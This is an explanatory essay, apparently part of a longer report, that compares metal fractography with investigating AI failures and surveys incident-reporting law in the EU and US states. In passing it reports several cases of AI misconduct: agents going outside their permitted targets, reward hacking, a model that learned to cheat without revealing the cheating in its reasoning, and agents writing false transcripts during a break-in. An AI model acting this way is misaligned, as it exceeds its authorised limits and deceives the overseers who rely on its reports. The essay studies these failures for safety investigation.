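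Even striations do not always correspond to single load cycles. *A Brief History of Fractography* (Lynch and Moutsos) reports that the one-to-one match holds only at intermediate values of ΔK, the range of stress intensity at the crack tip. At lower values the crack advances more slowly, but the striations in many materials stay about 80 to 300 nanometres apart. In one test on an aluminium alloy, engineers applied an extra-large load after every 100 cycles. Only 40 small striations appeared between the large ones, so an analyst who assumed one per cycle would have undercounted the cycles by 60%.

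This need not contradict the review by McEvily and Matsunaga, which found that cracks in steels and aluminium alloys advance on every cycle. Lynch and Moutsos suggest that a slow crack may advance on every cycle but leave a visible ridge only after it has moved a certain distance. Either way, the exception appears in many materials under similar conditions, and an analyst can estimate ΔK from the stress and the crack's length to see whether it applies.

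There is no comparable rule for features in a language model. Researchers normally train a separate sparse autoencoder, the tool that breaks activations down into features, for each model, and the resulting features depend partly on the tool. *SharedSAE* (2026), which proposes a common set of features for different models, cites an earlier study, *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*. If two autoencoders can find different features in the same data, failing to find a feature in a new model may reveal little about that model.

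The best evidence that features do carry over comes from *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026). Its researchers gave each model an adapter that translates its activations into a common form, then trained a single autoencoder on the translated activations of four models. The autoencoder has 32,768 features, of which 32 are active at a time. To compare two models on the same text, the researchers calculated

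J = (features active in both models) / (features active in at least one)

J was between 0.59 and 0.61 for every pair of the four models. If x of the 32 features match, J is x / (64 − x), so 0.6 means that about 24 match. Two random sets of 32 would share an average of only 0.03. The overlap was just as high for OLMo, a fifth model that the researchers left out when training the autoencoder.

This is strong evidence that different models represent many of the same things. But the researchers' two example features respond to numbers and to nationalities, which any model of ordinary text needs to represent. An investigator is more likely to want a feature for something like "this target is only simulated", which could be among the quarter that don't match. Two features that respond to the same text may also affect behaviour differently.

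*Less is Enough* (2026) offers indirect evidence that different models share features. The researchers found features that a model's training data had not activated and generated examples to cover them. Examples based on a Llama model's features also improved Mistral and Qwen models, and Qwen improved more with these than with examples based on its own features. The researchers infer that the models share a feature space, but varied training examples could help any model, whether or not its features resemble Llama's.

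An investigator would find it more useful to know that changing a feature has the same effect in different models. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) cites a study that, judging by its title, found that interventions on activations can be transferred between models. One of the failures in the earlier sections also gives some support, because two research teams using different tools on different models found that features for familiar names control whether a model answers or declines. That mechanism is probably common, but it is one of very few that researchers have traced in more than one model.

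### Which failures recur

The same failures recur across models more clearly than the same features do. Agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic went outside their permitted targets after finding that their task was impossible or that their target had disappeared. OpenAI's reward for a nerdy personality favoured mentions of goblins, much as an earlier reward for positive sentiment had favoured mentions of wedding parties. These cases share an explanation, which is that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever accompanies a high score, in any model. If AI investigation has a counterpart to the physics of cracks, it may lie in how training works rather than in the features of finished models.

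Such a rule helps investigators decide where to look, but it is much less precise than a striation. They can use it to predict that a badly designed reward will have side effects, but not specific ones such as goblins. Similar behaviour can also have different causes. One Claude model responded to evidence that its target was real, Mythos 5 hardly did, and Opus 4.7 already had that information, so a warning that the target was real would not have prevented all three attacks.

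Investigative methods do not always work on other models either. Two techniques that exposed one model's secret objective almost always failed on a Llama model with the same planted objective. Verbalizers, which describe activations in sentences, worked on altered versions of the models they came from, but those versions were much closer to the originals than a new generation of models would be.

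### How fractography became reliable

Fracture surfaces were once as hard to interpret as an AI model's activations are now. In 1722 the French scientist René de Réaumur sorted iron into seven classes by how its fracture surfaces looked, which helped people judge its quality but did not explain how it had broken. In the early 1840s an engineer described a broken railway axle that looked crystalline around the edge and fibrous in the middle. Some investigators concluded that vibration had turned the metal into crystals. They had described the surface accurately but misinterpreted it, since metal is already made of crystals and the pattern came from how the axle had failed.

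Carl Zapffe, an American metallurgist, explains in *The insides of metals* (1950) that the difficulty of getting a lens close to a jagged surface discouraged scientists from examining fractures under a microscope for more than two centuries. He and a colleague published the first detailed photographs of fractures at high magnification in 1943. The word "fractography" first appeared in 1944 according to Parrington and in 1945 according to Lynch and Moutsos.

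It then took years to understand striations:

- In 1950 Zapffe and another colleague reported them in an aluminium alloy, but thought they reflected a cell-like structure in the metal.
- In 1956 the French metallurgist Charles Crussard, who had developed much sharper electron microscope images, recognised them as positions of the crack front. He first thought each took about ten load cycles.
- In 1957 Peter Forsyth suggested that each took one.
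- In 1958 David Ryder tested this by briefly lowering the load after every 18 cycles. Each dip left a larger striation, with 18 small ones in between.

The Comet inquiry took place in 1954, after striations were first reported but before anyone understood them, so its investigators could not have dated the crack by counting them, however well the surface had survived. By 1960 a journal for aircraft engineers had published Forsyth and Ryder's *Fatigue Fracture*, which described the study of fatigue surfaces under the microscope. The first commercial scanning electron microscope followed in 1965. It dealt with the difficulty Zapffe had described by keeping far more of a rough surface in focus than an optical microscope could.

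This history is the best argument that the gap between the two fields is temporary. Fifteen years passed between Zapffe's first photographs and Ryder's experiment, and the attribution graphs and verbalizers in the AI cases date from only 2025 and 2026. AI researchers can also do experiments like Ryder's much more easily. They have already planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of one model, and they can switch off a suspected feature and run the model again. If shared sets of features prove reliable, researchers might need to interpret each feature only once.

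### Why the gap may last

Metallurgists had time to learn because the materials they studied hardly changed. An aluminium alloy made today to a 1958 specification will crack as it did for Ryder. By contrast, when Anthropic published its assessment of Mythos 5, it already had two newer models for comparison, and they behaved differently. Fractographers also have to be careful when they move between materials, since fracture surfaces are harder to read in titanium alloys than in aluminium ones. If every new model is like a new alloy, investigators may have to start again several times a year.

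Training can also make the evidence in a model harder to read, whereas metal does not become harder to read when investigators learn how to read it. When OpenAI's researchers penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, it could learn to cheat without writing about it. Features might become less reliable evidence in the same way if developers trained models to avoid the ones that investigators look for.

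A version of Ryder's experiment could help decide between these views. Researchers would find a feature that causes a failure in one model and identify its match in the next. They would predict the effect of suppressing the match before trying it. Correct predictions over several generations of models would show that a feature can have a lasting meaning. The shared-feature results don't yet show this. For now, an explanation from an earlier model is a good lead for investigating a new one, but investigators still have to test it on the new model.

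### What the law requires

Both fields can study only the evidence that someone has kept. Under US federal regulations, an aircraft's operator must preserve the wreckage and all records of the flight until the NTSB takes custody or releases them. Until then, the wreckage may be moved only to rescue people, prevent further damage to it or protect the public. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main international agreement on civil aviation, requires investigating authorities to be independent. The NTSB still relies on manufacturers for much of its testing, but it controls the evidence and publishes its own conclusions.

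The closest equivalent in the European Union is Article 73 of the AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text as amended in July 2026. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems on the EU market, such as those used in hiring, policing or running power supplies. The provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days if critical infrastructure has been seriously disrupted.

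The provider then investigates the incident itself. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. This protects evidence less well than the aviation rule does, because the provider doesn't need the authorities' permission. Article 73 also doesn't mention keeping transcripts.

In practice this reporting duty has not started, because the amendments postponed the rules that define high-risk systems, and no system legally counts as high-risk until those rules apply. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, therefore gives the starting date for reporting as 2 December 2027 for most uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys. On paper the duty has applied since 2 August 2026, because the amendments did not name Article 73. Future of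 Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reported in summer 2026 that the European Commission had not yet published its final guidance on Article 73.

Two other EU rules matter more at present. Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, and the Commission has published a form for reporting serious incidents with those models. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, describes a requirement to keep incident documentation for at least five years, which appears to come from the Commission's voluntary code of practice for such models. The July amendments also allow the EU's AI Office to order some companies to keep data the Office needs to check compliance, though an order helps only if it arrives before the company deletes the data.

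Of the three US states with laws on the most advanced models, only California has one in force in December 2026. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The report only has to give the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer that removes sensitive information from documents it must publish has to keep the originals for five years, but the reporting rules don't require it to preserve the weights or transcripts from an incident.

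Many serious failures also fall outside the definition. Most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophe (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over a billion dollars in damage). The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases the risk of such a catastrophe. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state did not consider the Hugging Face break-in serious enough to qualify. The agents' false transcripts could count as deception, but it is hard to establish how they affected the risk of a catastrophe.

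OpenAI originally opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the break-in, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) likewise concludes that the state must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that the law shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. According to IRMI, a report contains the same four items as in California. Faster reports would give investigators a better chance of requesting logs before a company deletes them, but the reports would contain little evidence.

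Illinois comes closest to requiring independent scrutiny. Its law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the start of its audit requirement. Large developers must then have an outside audit every year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the report. These audits examine a company's risks and precautions in general, whereas an accident investigator starts from a particular failure and needs the evidence from that day.

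Ordinary US court rules fill part of the gap, because a company that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence. But that duty protects the parties to the lawsuit and doesn't give safety investigators access to the evidence. Much therefore depends on what companies choose to do. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy that sells failure investigations, advises them to preserve the system's data before recreating the failure under controlled conditions.
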